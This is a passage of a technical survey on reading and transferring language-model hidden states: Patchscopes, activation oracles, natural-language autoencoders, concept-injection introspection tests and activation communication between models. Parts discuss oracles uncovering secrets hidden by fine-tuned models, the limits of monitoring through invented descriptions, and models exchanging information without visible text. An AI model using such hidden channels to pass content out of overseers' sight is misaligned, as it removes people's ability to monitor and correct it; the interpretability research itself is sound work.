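All these methods choose layers mainly for their effect on the target behaviour, although GRACE's score also reflects the quality of the answer. Raj also tested other abilities, but only after choosing the layer, so its search could not pick a layer that steers slightly less well but does less damage. At the chosen layer, Raj picked the push that changed the behaviour most without appearing to lower the score on any of three general tests by more than three percentage points. On fresh questions, 73 percent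 of these pushes still changed the behaviour and stayed within that limit. On maths problems, which the limit did not cover, accuracy fell by about 10 points on average.

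## Asking a model to describe a state placed inside it

A probe answers one fixed question about a state, and a lens returns only a list of words. Researchers can get an answer in sentences by placing the state inside a running language model and asking the model about it. The answer depends on the layer the state comes from, the layer it is inserted into, and the information already in the answering model.

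### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, made this a general method. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model has encoded at the word "States" in a sentence about the United States. The researcher runs the model on that sentence and saves the state at "States" after layer $\ell$. The model then runs on a second prompt, "The largest city in x", and the researcher overwrites the state at "x" after layer $\ell^*$:

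$$h_{x}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f\big(h_{\text{States}}^{\ell}\big)$$

Within a single model, $f$ usually leaves the state unchanged. That state is the only information from the original sentence that reaches the second run. The model continues the text, and the researcher checks whether the continuation includes "New York City". Biran and colleagues used this method to find John Lennon in the state at the last token of "Imagine".

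The logit lens is the special case in which $\ell^*$ is the last layer. No blocks remain above it, so the second prompt has no effect. With a lower $\ell^*$, the remaining blocks can process the state further, which makes the method more powerful but harder to interpret. The state at "States" may only identify the country, and the upper blocks may then retrieve its largest city. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the later computation can get the answer from the state, not that the state contains it.

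Across 12 kinds of facts in GPT-J, the method did significantly better than linear probes on six and significantly worse on one, although it needed no training data. It identified the chief executive of a company 48 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the probe. But a probe can only choose among answers it saw in training, and most chief executives run only one company, so the right name was rarely available to it. The result for the phase of a substance (92 percent against 74) is more convincing, because there are few possible answers. The scoring also favoured the new method, because an answer counted as correct if any target layer produced it within 20 tokens.

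### How the source and target layers affect the answer

In GPT-J, the method worked best when the source and target layers were in the lower to middle part of the stack. It worked less well with states from late source layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think this is because these states have shifted towards predicting the next word, so the blocks above the target layer can't easily extract the fact.

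Late target layers do worse for a different reason, which shows up when Vicuna 13B describes the name "Paris Hilton". Here the researchers read the state at the name's last token and wrote it at the same layer in a prompt asking for a description:

| Layer read and written | What the model describes |
|---|---|
| 1 | a type of pasta |
| 2 to 4 | the Hilton hotel company |
| 5 and 6 | a socialite and television personality |
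| 7 to 10 | a placeholder or variable |

The first three rows show the token's state gradually taking in the rest of the name. The model seems to start from "ton", perhaps by way of "rigatoni", and reaches the person by layer 5. The last row doesn't show that the person is gone from the state at layer 7, because overwriting "x" after layer 7 changes only what blocks 8 and above store for that token in the KV cache. The lower blocks still hold "x", and the model can read it there when generating each word after the first. Reading at layer 7 and writing at layer 2 would show whether the person is still in the state.

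The target layer also mattered when Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the method to repair two-hop questions, such as one about the chief executive of the company that created Visual Basic Script. They moved the state from the end of the question to the token just before "the company". This worked best with target layers 6 to 16, and better on average when the target was no higher than the source. They attribute the failures at higher target layers to the model having already processed the request for a chief executive and copied the result to the end of the prompt. Over 46 questions, accuracy rose from 20 to 50 percent, again counting a question as correct if any pair of layers worked. Asking the model to think step by step gave 36 percent, but it had only 20 tokens to do so.

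### Training a model to answer questions about states

Ordinary training doesn't require a model to answer questions about a state from its own middle layers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Activation Oracles*. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study, usually with a small set of added weights. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the states come from, followed by a question mark as a placeholder for each state, and then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

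The oracle trained on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, it had to predict the text just before or after the tokens that the states came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, and 64,000 asked about a chat model's instructions.

The states came in equal shares from 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way up the model. They enter the oracle much lower, after its second block, where the software scales each state to the length of the placeholder's own state and adds the two. Adding them this early limits the problem that Patchscopes had with "x", because only the first two blocks still store the unaltered placeholder. Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding the states after the first block, which lowered scores by 1 to 11 percent in Llama-3.3-70B but did not change the training loss in two smaller models.

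The oracle answered yes-or-no questions about equally well for states from 25 to 75 percent of the model's depth, including two depths it had not been trained on. It did much worse for states from 0 and 10 percent. Those layers may contain less of the relevant information, or the oracle may be unable to read them. Training an oracle on early layers would help distinguish between these explanations.

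Depth mattered more on harder tests. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret, for example to hint at a word without saying it. On all three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse with states taken 75 percent of the way through the model than with states taken halfway through. With the halfway states, it named the hidden word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

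Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, searched for the best depth more finely. They found that layer 22, at 62 percent of the depth, was the best single layer to read. It scored 0.025 higher than layer 18 on their set of tests, in which guessing scores zero. Reading layers 21 to 25 together brought a gain of 0.05. Both gains are modest compared with that from the full set of improvements, which raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435. The largest single gain, 0.066, came from better training questions.

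They also doubled the strength of the inserted state, which helped slightly overall and noticeably reduced invented answers. If the inserted state and the placeholder's own state are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between their sum and the inserted state is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Doubling the inserted state raises it to $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.89, so the placeholder interferes less.

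### Descriptions that have to rebuild the state

Oracles learn from questions whose answers the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. They trained one model to describe a state in words and a second to rebuild the state from the description alone. With $h$ for the original state, $z$ for the description and $R(z)$ for the rebuilt state, training minimizes

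$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The first model receives the state in place of a token's embedding, at the bottom of the stack. The second is a copy of the studied model, cut off at the layer the state came from, with a linear map at the end. Both first train on summaries written by another model, because a copy without this training produces nonsense when a middle-layer state is placed among its embeddings. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the states.

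| Method | Layer read | Layer written | Type of write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, facts in GPT-J | lower to middle works best | lower to middle works best | replaces the state |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 25, 50 or 75% of depth | after block 2 | adds, equal length |
| Bauer and colleagues | 62% of depth, or five layers | after block 2 | adds, double length |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | one middle-to-late layer | embedding | replaces the embedding |

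Training evidently lets a model use states inserted far below the layer they came from. The best entry point may depend on the kind of training. Bauer and colleagues found that replacing the embedding worked much worse in Qwen3-8B, though they did not test this formally. Karvonen and colleagues did insert states at the bottom of Claude Haiku 3.5, but they trained all of that model's weights.

Researchers can also use the second model to test a description by writing to the studied model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, rebuilt a state from each version, and added the difference between the two states to the model's state at the line break. When they added it at sufficient strength,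 the rhyme changed about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". They suggest that the other attempts may have failed because the plan matters most at another layer, is spread over several tokens, or was lost in the rebuilding.

### How much of a description is invented

Oracles give fluent answers whether or not they have extracted any information from the activations. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested a released oracle on 77 questions about step-by-step reasoning and judged 49.4 percent of its answers vague or generic. Some of the specific answers were wrong. When the model was counting arrangements of plates, the oracle described the letters in "BANANA". On arithmetic problems, it repeatedly gave 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369.

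Bauer and colleagues combined four tests into one score, where higher means less made-up content. The score rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent as they made their changes, leaving aside an early step in which more specific answers gave the judge more to mark wrong. Because it averages very different tests, such as identifying the subject of a problem and predicting a number, a score of 84.6 percent doesn't mean that about 15 percent of statements are false.

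One remedy is to ask several times and keep only the answers that mostly agree. On the hidden-word test, a single answer was right 46.6 percent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per question and kept only words on which at least eight agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but only 19.4 percent of the questions passed. That leaves about 18 correct answers per hundred questions instead of 47. Agreement also can't reveal a fixed habit, because an oracle that gave "12" for every sum would be perfectly consistent.

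Descriptions from which the state must be rebuilt also contain inventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the details are often false, though the theme is right. For a text about a dynasty, for instance, the description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains why training does little to remove such details. The researchers used the rebuilt states to choose between a true account of a state and a rival. The true account won all 320 comparisons when the rival described a different state, but only 56 to 64 percent when the rival was a fluent version of the true account with one, two or four claims changed to false ones.

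Changing one token in a description turned the state rebuilt from it by 1.6 degrees, but the rebuilt state was already 22 degrees from the original. For vectors of length one, an error of 22 degrees is a squared distance of $2 - 2\cos 22^\circ \approx 0.146$. If a false word, such as the name of the wrong king, turns the rebuilt state at right angles to the existing error, the squared distance grows by only about half a percent.

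### Where a correct description comes from

Even a correct description may draw little on the information researchers hoped to read from the state. More than half of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby text, so the oracle can reconstruct the words around a state and answer from those, as anyone with the transcript could. Researchers call this text inversion.

The cleanest test keeps the tokens the same and changes the text before them, so the states differ. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, one with all the necessary facts and one missing a fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They found 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occur naturally in the model's reasoning in both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never named the missing fact.

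This shows that the oracle's verdict hardly depended on the context. But the model's states may not have contained any information about the gap for the oracle to read, which a probe trained on the same states could test. Bauer and colleagues report clear improvement on a same-tokens test in their set, so the failure may be partly due to training.

Other results from Jakkli and colleagues are more compatible with the oracle actually reading the model's internal state. They asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 percent of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5 percent remained after they removed cases that another model could answer from the preceding text. In a follow-up, they edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from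 just before the tokens it was reading.

Giving the describing model states from more tokens reduces invention, but it also makes text inversion easier. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a describing model that received 12 neighbouring states copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for one that received a single state. A separate rebuilding model given only the last 12 tokens of text, with no description, recovered 64 percent of the variance, compared with about 80 percent using descriptions from the 12 states. A high reconstruction score can therefore come largely from quotation, although the paper's other tests showed no sign that this was a serious problem yet.

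The describing model may also be able to answer from its own training, without using the inserted state. An oracle built from Qwen has the same pretraining as Qwen, which included material about topics that the chat model avoids. Jakkli and colleagues asked one such oracle about censored subjects with and without inserted states, and it revealed the censored information more readily without them. The oracle training had apparently made the model less likely to avoid these subjects, and its answers could easily be mistaken for a successful reading of the states.

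To rule this out, researchers need facts that the describing model has never learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained a copy of the studied model on the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 invented people, shuffling the details so that a name gave no clue to them. The oracle, which came from the original model, received only the states for "My name is" and a name, and had to answer questions such as what that person likes to eat.

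In the three open models, oracles answered about 14 percent of these questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained model. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35 percent. When asked directly, the open models answered over 80 percent correctly. The oracles therefore seem to extract some information from the states, but far less than the models can provide. Giving the oracles the states for the wrong person would show how much of the 14 percent comes from guessing popular foods.

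As another control, Karvonen and colleagues ran the same prompt through a model before and after fine-tuning and gave the oracle only the difference between the states. The subtraction cancels out whatever both runs encode about the prompt. With the oracle's help, an automated investigator could still identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, even when the prompt was a harmless request for a joke. The investigator also talked to both models before answering, so the oracle may account for only part of its success.

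It is unclear whether a describing model benefits from being a copy of the model it describes. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models explained their own computations better than other models could. But in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a separate model with 4 billion parameters described the states of larger models better than describers matched to those models did. The separate model was also trained differently from the matched describers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using a copy. Still, it suggests that good descriptions don't require anything like self-knowledge.

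### Asking a model about its own state

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) steered a chat model with the vector for a known concept and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. This method is called concept injection. Conversation alone can't establish whether a model has access to its own states, because a made-up report can sound just like a true one. With concept injection, the experimenter can check the model's report against the concept that was injected.

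To succeed, the model has to name the injected concept, and it has to show that it recognizes an injected thought before it mentions that concept. The order matters because the vector also pushes the model to write about the concept. Once an off-topic word is in the text, the model can infer from it that something is wrong, much as Llama-3.3-70B sometimes did when it broke off a steered answer to correct itself.

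Lindsey injected 50 concepts at different layers. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at one layer about two thirds of the way up, succeeding in about 20 percent of trials. Most other models also peaked in the upper half, though not always as sharply. When the injection came at still higher layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned the concept without recognizing an injected thought, or recognized the injection only after mentioning the concept.

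The layers where a write can make the model mention a concept therefore differ from those where the model can notice it. A late write can still make a word more likely, as late steering does, but few blocks remain that could turn the disturbance into a report. The two-thirds figure needs some caution because Lindsey, like Wang and colleagues in their steering tests, computed a new vector at each layer, so a layer may do badly only because it represents the concept poorly.

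### Noticing a concept or noticing a disturbance

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment in large open models and found that the models could detect that something had happened even when they could not reliably identify the concept. This is evidence that a model might sense that something is unusual without having any access to what it is. When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete things, as one would expect from a model that has to answer with little information.

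*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores detecting an injected thought separately from naming it. The prompt tells the model that the researcher will inject a thought on half of the trials and that the rest are controls. One judge decides whether the model claimed to detect a thought, another decides whether it also named the right concept, and a third scores trials in which the model has to name a concept whether or not it detected one.

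The models detected a moderate share of the injections and never reported one on control trials, so a general tendency to say yes can't explain the reports. The injected vector could still push the model towards "yes" whatever the question. Researchers could test for that by keeping the same vector in place and asking unrelated questions whose answer is plainly no. Macar and colleagues' own analysis counts against a simple version of this explanation, since they traced detection to MLPs responding to many directions and found no single direction that accounted for it.

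Correct naming is hard to interpret because the injected vector itself makes the right word more likely. Luck doesn't explain a rate of 20 percent, since with 50 concepts, a model that always guessed the same one would be right 2 percent of the time. But suppose a model detects a disturbance in 40 percent of trials, and the vector separately makes the right word come out half the time. The model would then meet both requirements in 20 percent of trials, although it detected only that something was wrong and steering supplied the word.

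Forcing a model to name a concept even when it has detected nothing helps test whether detection and naming are linked. If the model names the injected concept no more often after detecting it than when forced to name one without detecting anything, the two abilities are not linked. Even a link would need careful interpretation, since a stronger disturbance could make both detection and correct naming more likely. Injecting random noise of the same length as the concept vector shows how often a model reports a thought when there is no concept to find.

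An outside model can also detect a disturbance, without the steered model reporting on itself. When Jakkli and colleagues steered a model weakly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected a shift from the model's states. Another model that read only the output found no change, so the oracle's success here can't come from the visible text.

The detection rate also reflects how willing a model is to say yes. Macar and colleagues found that the ability to detect a planted state comes mainly from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But removing the directions associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50 percent, and adding a trained steering vector improved it by about 75 percent. The oracles have a similar bias. On a test for flattery, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle was 50 percent accurate, no better than chance, because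 it tended to answer "No". When they compared its scores for "Yes" and "No", it ranked a flattering case above an honest one 83 percent of the time.

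## Sending a hidden state from one model to another

Researchers can also insert one model's hidden state into a second model that is working on its own task. If the second model can use the state, the first can pass on what it has computed without writing any text. The result depends on which layer the state is read from in the first model and which layer it is written to in the second. It also depends on how the state is translated, because the two models may represent the same information along different directions.

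### Overwriting the last token's state

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, use a sender A and a receiver B. A processes its prompt up to layer $k$, while B processes its own prompt up to layer $j$ and pauses. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two models' states at the last tokens of their prompts. The software replaces $b$ with one of these:

$$\text{sum: } a+b \qquad\quad \text{mean: } \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) \qquad\quad \text{replace: } a$$

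B then continues from layer $j+1$ and generates its answer. Its states at earlier tokens stay as they were.

Ramesh and Li first tried this on two games in which only A has the information B needs. In Countries, A reads a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and B has to say which country Alice is in. In Tip Sheets, A reads news about three companies, and B has to choose one to invest in. A and B are copies of the same Llama model, so A's hidden states can be passed to B without conversion.

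| What B receives | Countries, 3B model | Countries, 8B model | Tip Sheets, 3B model | Tip Sheets, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2% | 39% | 54% |
| A message in words | 69% | 77% | 74% | 86% |
| Sum of the two states | 34% | 71% | 50% | 86% |
| Mean of the two states | 36% | 70% | 80% | 93% |
| A's state instead of its own | 78% | 83% | 90% | 96% |
| A's whole prompt | 84% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

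Replacing B's state with $a$ worked best. Ramesh and Li suggest that this is because B could have produced $a$ itself, whereas the sum is about twice the usual length. B loses its own state at the last token, but it can still read its question from the earlier tokens.

The lead over messages in words is less certain than the lead over sums and means. Countries has only 100 prompts, so a score of 83 percent has a margin of error of about seven points. Ramesh and Li also chose the layers after testing 900 combinations on the same two games, which favours the transfer.

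### Why layer 26?

Ramesh and Li argue that middle layers contain information that text leaves out. By about halfway up, the state for a person or place includes many facts about it, and later layers keep only what helps predict the next word. They also cite probes that do best somewhat above halfway and worse near the top. If this explains why the transfer works, the best layer to read should be near the middle.

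They tested every combination of $k$ and $j$ from 1 to 30, and roughly $k = j = 26$ worked best. The sweep must have used the 8B model, which has 32 layers, because the 3B model has only 28. Layer 26 is 81 percent of the way up. That may still be below the point where the model starts to discard information, but the argument gives no reason to prefer layer 26 to layer 16. In Patchscopes, states from the lower to middle layers of GPT-J had worked best.

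The best choice for each layer also depends on the other. B's block 27 was trained on the output of block 26, so a state from A's layer 16 might contain more information but still be less useful there. Holding $j$ fixed while varying $k$ would test the argument more directly. The sweep includes those comparisons, but Ramesh and Li discuss only its best point.

After a write at layer 26, B has only six blocks left to derive "Greece" from the Acropolis. In Gemma, nine blocks were not enough to derive "Sacramento" from California at the last token. The Countries game may be easier because A's state for the Acropolis probably already contains "Greece", so B's upper blocks only have to select it.

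### Two models with the same question

Ramesh and Li then gave the same questions to two different models, with Llama-3.2-3B as A and Llama-3.1-8B as B. They again replaced B's hidden state with A's at layer 26. They compared the result with a debate in which the two models read each other's answers and revise their own. The transfer's largest gain over the debate was on formal logic, where it scored 47 percent against 37, a relative improvement of 27 percent. On maths word problems it scored lower, 64 percent against 75. Across all 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the transfer averaged 62.7 percent and the debate 60.7.

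The transfer takes less compute than communicating in words, because A runs only once and only up to layer $k$. Ramesh and Li estimate that it takes less than a quarter as much. But their formula assumes that A reprocesses its whole prompt for every token it writes, which a KV cache makes unnecessary. With a 100-token prompt and a 50-token message, A processes 5,000 tokens under their formula but only about 150 with a cache. The transfer still takes less compute, because A processes only the 100 prompt tokens and skips its top layers.

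It is less clear what B gets from A. On high school psychology, A alone scored 30 percent, B alone 65 percent, and B with A's state 85 percent. While writing its answer, B can read the inserted state only at a single token, in blocks 27 to 32. Some of the gain may come from a change in how the answer begins. In the paper's psychology and biology examples, B works through numbered steps after the transfer, which neither model did alone.

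When A was another copy of the 8B model, and the state came from the end of an answer A had written, B also scored 85 percent. That answer may have contained useful reasoning, but A had no knowledge that B lacked. Inserting A's state from an unrelated question would show how much of the gain depends on the state's contents.

Translating A's states for B changed the scores considerably, even though the layers stayed the same. A's states have 3,072 dimensions and B's have 4,096. In the basic version, the software overwrites the last 3,072 numbers of $b$ with $a$. Ramesh and Li also trained a matrix $W$ to predict B's state from A's on the same sentence, and inserted $Wa$. This raised scores on four of the seven benchmarks and lowered them on the other three, including a drop from 85 to 70 percent in psychology. They trained $W$ on 3,072 sentences from the web, one per input dimension, so it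 could in principle fit all of them exactly and still fail on other text. When they trained it on maths problems instead, accuracy on new problems rose from 66 to 78 percent.

### Connecting many layers

A transfer at one layer requires choosing that layer in advance. *LLM Augmented LLMs* (Bansal, Samanta and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with CALM, which connects two models at several depths. Both models' weights stay fixed, and only the connections are trained, on a few examples of the target task. Each connection is an attention step in which the queries come from B's states and the keys and values come from A's states, projected to B's width. The output goes into B's residual stream. CALM spaces the connected layers evenly through each model, so it can pair models of different depths. It needs new training for each pair of models, as Ramesh and Li point out.

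Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, work on the KV cache instead of the residual stream. Both models read the question, and a small trained network called a fuser then changes what the receiver has stored. Write $C_n$ for the receiver's keys and values at layer $n$, and $C^S_{m}$ for the sender's at the layer $m$ paired with it. The update is

$$C_n \leftarrow C_n + g_n\,F_n\big(C_n,\; C^S_{m}\big)$$

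where $F_n$ is the fuser and $g_n$ is a gate that training sets to 0 or 1 for each layer. Since the fuser can change the cache at every layer, the tokens of the answer can read the new information at whatever height they normally look for it.

Fu and colleagues pair layers from the top down, starting with the last layer of each model, until every layer of the shallower model has a partner. They also tried pairing layers at the same relative depth. With a 28-layer receiver and a 36-layer sender, the first rule pairs the receiver's layer 14 with the sender's layer 22, and the second pairs it with layer 18. The first rule worked only slightly better. The exact pairing may matter little because the fuser is trained on whichever pairs are chosen.

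Their ablation shows that the way of writing matters more. These are average accuracies on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender:

| What happens to the receiver's cache | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% |
| The translated sender cache replaces it | 20.7% |
| The fuser adds to it at all layers | 44.9% |
| The fuser adds to it at layers with open gates | 48.0% |

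Replacing the cache made the receiver perform worse than it did alone. Adding to the cache keeps the receiver's own information, so translation errors do less damage.

The number of open gates depends on the training data, so an open gate may not mean that its layer benefits from communication. Over 98 percent of the gates were open after training on general instructions, compared with about 53 percent after training on exam questions.

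Testing one layer at a time can hide a benefit that appears when all layers are used together. In a preliminary experiment, Fu and colleagues had a 28-layer model read worked examples before a question, then deleted the examples from the cache and kept only the question's entries. Accuracy rose from 58.4 to 62.3 percent, so reading the examples had improved what the model stored about the question. When they used the improved entries at only one layer, accuracy fell for 26 of the 28 layers and rose by at most 0.1 points for the other two. The single-layer results were probably worse because each layer's entries work best alongside entries from the same run.

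Most of the gain in the table also doesn't depend on the sender being a different model. When Fu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B as both sender and receiver, the average reached 46.4 percent, so about 9.5 of the 11 points came from the trained fuser and a second copy of the same model. The evidence for real transfer is stronger with a better sender. With Qwen3-4B as the sender and a more complex fuser, accuracy on one science benchmark rose from 41 to 81 percent, close to the sender's own 87 percent.

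Across three senders, the method beat communication in words by 3.1 to 5.4 points on average. However, the text prompt told the sender to write one sentence of background knowledge without giving the answer. The cache had no such restriction, and the fuser had been trained while the text exchange had not.

### A close translation that fails

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested whether translating a hidden state accurately is enough for the receiving model to use it. They trained a linear map from the states of Pythia-160M to those of Pythia-410M, the receiver. The two models share a tokenizer and a basic design but differ in depth and width. They read from layer 8 of 12 and wrote to layer 16 of 24, the same relative depth, and chose these layers before the final run. After scaling to length one, the translated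 states had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the receiver's own states. The receiver then answered 396 multi-hop questions, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or phrase.

| What happens at layer 16 | Correct |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.8% |
| Receiver's own state, put back | 8.8% |
| Translated state, added weakly | 9.3% |
| Translated state, blended in at 30% | 4.9% |
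| Translated state replaces the original | 0.3% |
| The same, scaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Random vector of the usual length | 0.0% |

The unscaled translations had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the receiver's own states. Correcting the length hardly helped, so Zhang and Xin conclude that errors in direction account for most of the failure.

Such errors are possible even with a cosine of 0.97, which corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees. At that angle, a state of the right length still differs from its target by 23 percent of that length. In Gemma, edits of only 1 to 5 percent were enough to change which country the model answered about. The average cosine may also overstate the match if most states in the receiver point in a similar direction anyway. Comparing it with the cosine between states from different texts would show this.

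The experiment was also much better suited to finding harm than benefit. Both models received the whole question, and the map was trained to predict the receiver's own state. A perfect map would have given the receiver only what it already had, leaving accuracy at 8.8 percent. The sender, the smaller model, may have had nothing useful to add. Accuracy was no better when it sent a message in words (8.3 percent). In Ramesh and Li's games, by contrast, model A had information that model B lacked.

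The results also don't show whether layer 16 was a bad place to write. Putting the receiver's own state back changes nothing, so it only confirms that the software works. A better test would insert the receiver's own state from a version of the question that includes a hint. If inserting this state at layer 16 raised accuracy but inserting a translated state did not, the problem would be the translation. If neither raised accuracy, the layer could be the problem, or the receiver could be too weak to use the hint.

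Zhang and Xin limit their claim to one pair of models, one pair of layers, one kind of task and one linear map. They suggest training the map on how well the receiver answers instead of on how closely the states match. Fu and colleagues train their fuser this way.

### Exchanging states between versions of one model

Researchers can copy a hidden state between two versions of the same model, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version, without translating it. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only moderately, so a direction tends to keep its meaning. A shared architecture alone is not enough, because two models with the same architecture can use different coordinates. For example, all of the second model's weights might work in coordinates rotated by a matrix $Q$. Leaving aside the details of normalization, it would make the same predictions as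 the first model, but its state would be $Qh$ where the first model's is $h$, so copying $h$ into it would produce nonsense.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used this to study how post-training changes a model's judgments. One task was to say whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Probes could separate the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers often could not. Laubrock scores the answers with

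$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and $z$ converts it to standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0, and a negative $d'$ means that the model tends to give human texts higher "AI" scores than AI texts. On textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning lowered $d'$ from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 7B and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus 1.5 8B.

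To locate this change, Laubrock patched states from one version (the donor) into the other (the recipient) at the same layer and tokens. The share of the difference that crosses over is

$$\frac{d'_{\text{patched}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}{d'_{\text{donor}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}$$

If states from the base version of Apertus raised the fine-tuned version from −0.04 to 0.33, for example, the share would be 79 percent.

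From the middle layers upward, copying the hidden states at the tokens after the text, which include the question, transferred the change, but copying the states at the text's tokens did not. In the layers below the middle, the text's states also contributed in one of the two models.

This doesn't show that fine-tuning left the text's states unchanged, because information from the text may already have moved to later tokens before the middle layers. The results from layers below the middle are better evidence about the text's states, and those results differ between the two models.

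Laubrock also used model stitching, which joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other, and traced the change to weights in the early layers. The two results are compatible because changed weights in early layers can alter how the model processes the text at the question's tokens, and the effect can remain in those tokens' states in later layers.

The models started from the same weights, so their states are likely to be compatible, and Laubrock tested whether they are. One test was linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same inputs in a similar pattern. Rotating one model's states doesn't change the CKA score, so the score can't show that the models' coordinates match. Laubrock also measured how well the stitched models predicted ordinary text, which is a more relevant test.

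The same method gave a different result when post-training improved the answers. Several base models were poor at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", although probes could read the truth from their states almost perfectly. Post-training corrected their answers. By the middle layers, the improvement was again in the states after the statement. In lower layers, the states of the statement itself contributed in all four models that Laubrock traced, and strongly in one. The standard prompt for this task puts the question before the statement, so the model can begin to judge whether the statement is true while processing the statement's own tokens.

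## Two models that read and write each other at every token

When Ramesh and Li inserted one model's hidden state into another, information flowed in only one direction. If two models exchange states at every token, each can respond to what the other has just computed. Each model then needs both a read layer and a write layer, and the order of these four layers determines whether a signal can make a round trip, going out and coming back within a single token step.

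Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026) built a pair of this kind, which they call the Bicameral Model. The primary model receives the question and writes the answer. The auxiliary model can use a tool, such as a calculator, but its prompt contains only instructions for the tool, not the question. In the arithmetic experiments, both are copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. The researchers froze both models' weights and trained a connection between them. Software runs the two in lockstep, with each processing one token per step.

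Suppose the question is "What is 564 × 848?" While the primary processes the question, the auxiliary emits filler tokens. Once the auxiliary has received the operands through the connection, it writes `calc(564*848)`. The software runs the calculator and adds "=478272" to the auxiliary's text. The auxiliary's hidden states then carry the result back to the primary, which writes it in its answer without ever having to write a tool call.

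The connection can carry exact numbers. In another experiment, which used two copies of Qwen3-4B and a Python interpreter, one question was about a person who takes 139 steps around a circle of 11. The auxiliary had no access to the text, but it wrote a short program containing both numbers and the right formula. However, the pair scored 62.5 percent on a standard set of maths problems, while a single Qwen3-4B that reasoned at length scored 81.6 percent, so the connection did not necessarily make the larger model better overall.

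### The translation network and the gate

At each token, the software reads the auxiliary's state $h_a$ at one layer and mixes a translated version of it into the primary's state $h_p$ at another:

$$h_p \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,h_p + \sigma\,f(h_a), \qquad \sigma = \text{sigmoid}\big(g(h_p)\big)$$

The translation network $f$ is an MLP with three hidden layers. A much smaller network, $g$, controls the gate $\sigma$, which lies between 0 and 1. When $\sigma = 0$, the primary's state does not change. When $\sigma = 0.1$, the new state is nine tenths the primary's own state and one tenth the translation. A second translation network and gate carry signals from the primary to the auxiliary. In the arithmetic setup, the whole connection has 16 million parameters.

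Training rewards the primary for producing the right text and the auxiliary for producing the right tool calls. The translation therefore only has to be something the primary can use. It doesn't have to match a state the primary would have produced itself, as was required in Zhang and Xin's failed transfer.

Some versions leave out the translation and pass $h_a$ on directly, since the two models have the same weights. The translation network did best on plain arithmetic, but on word problems unlike those in training it scored 17.1 percent, compared with 22.2 percent for direct coupling. The direct versions could also include small sets of trained weights inside the models, so the translation network may not be the only difference.

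The gate's setting depends only on the primary's text so far. It cannot depend on the current message, because $g$ receives only the primary's own state. Earlier messages can affect that state only through the text, because every message enters the primary at its write layer, and the state arriving there depends only on lower layers, at this token and earlier ones.

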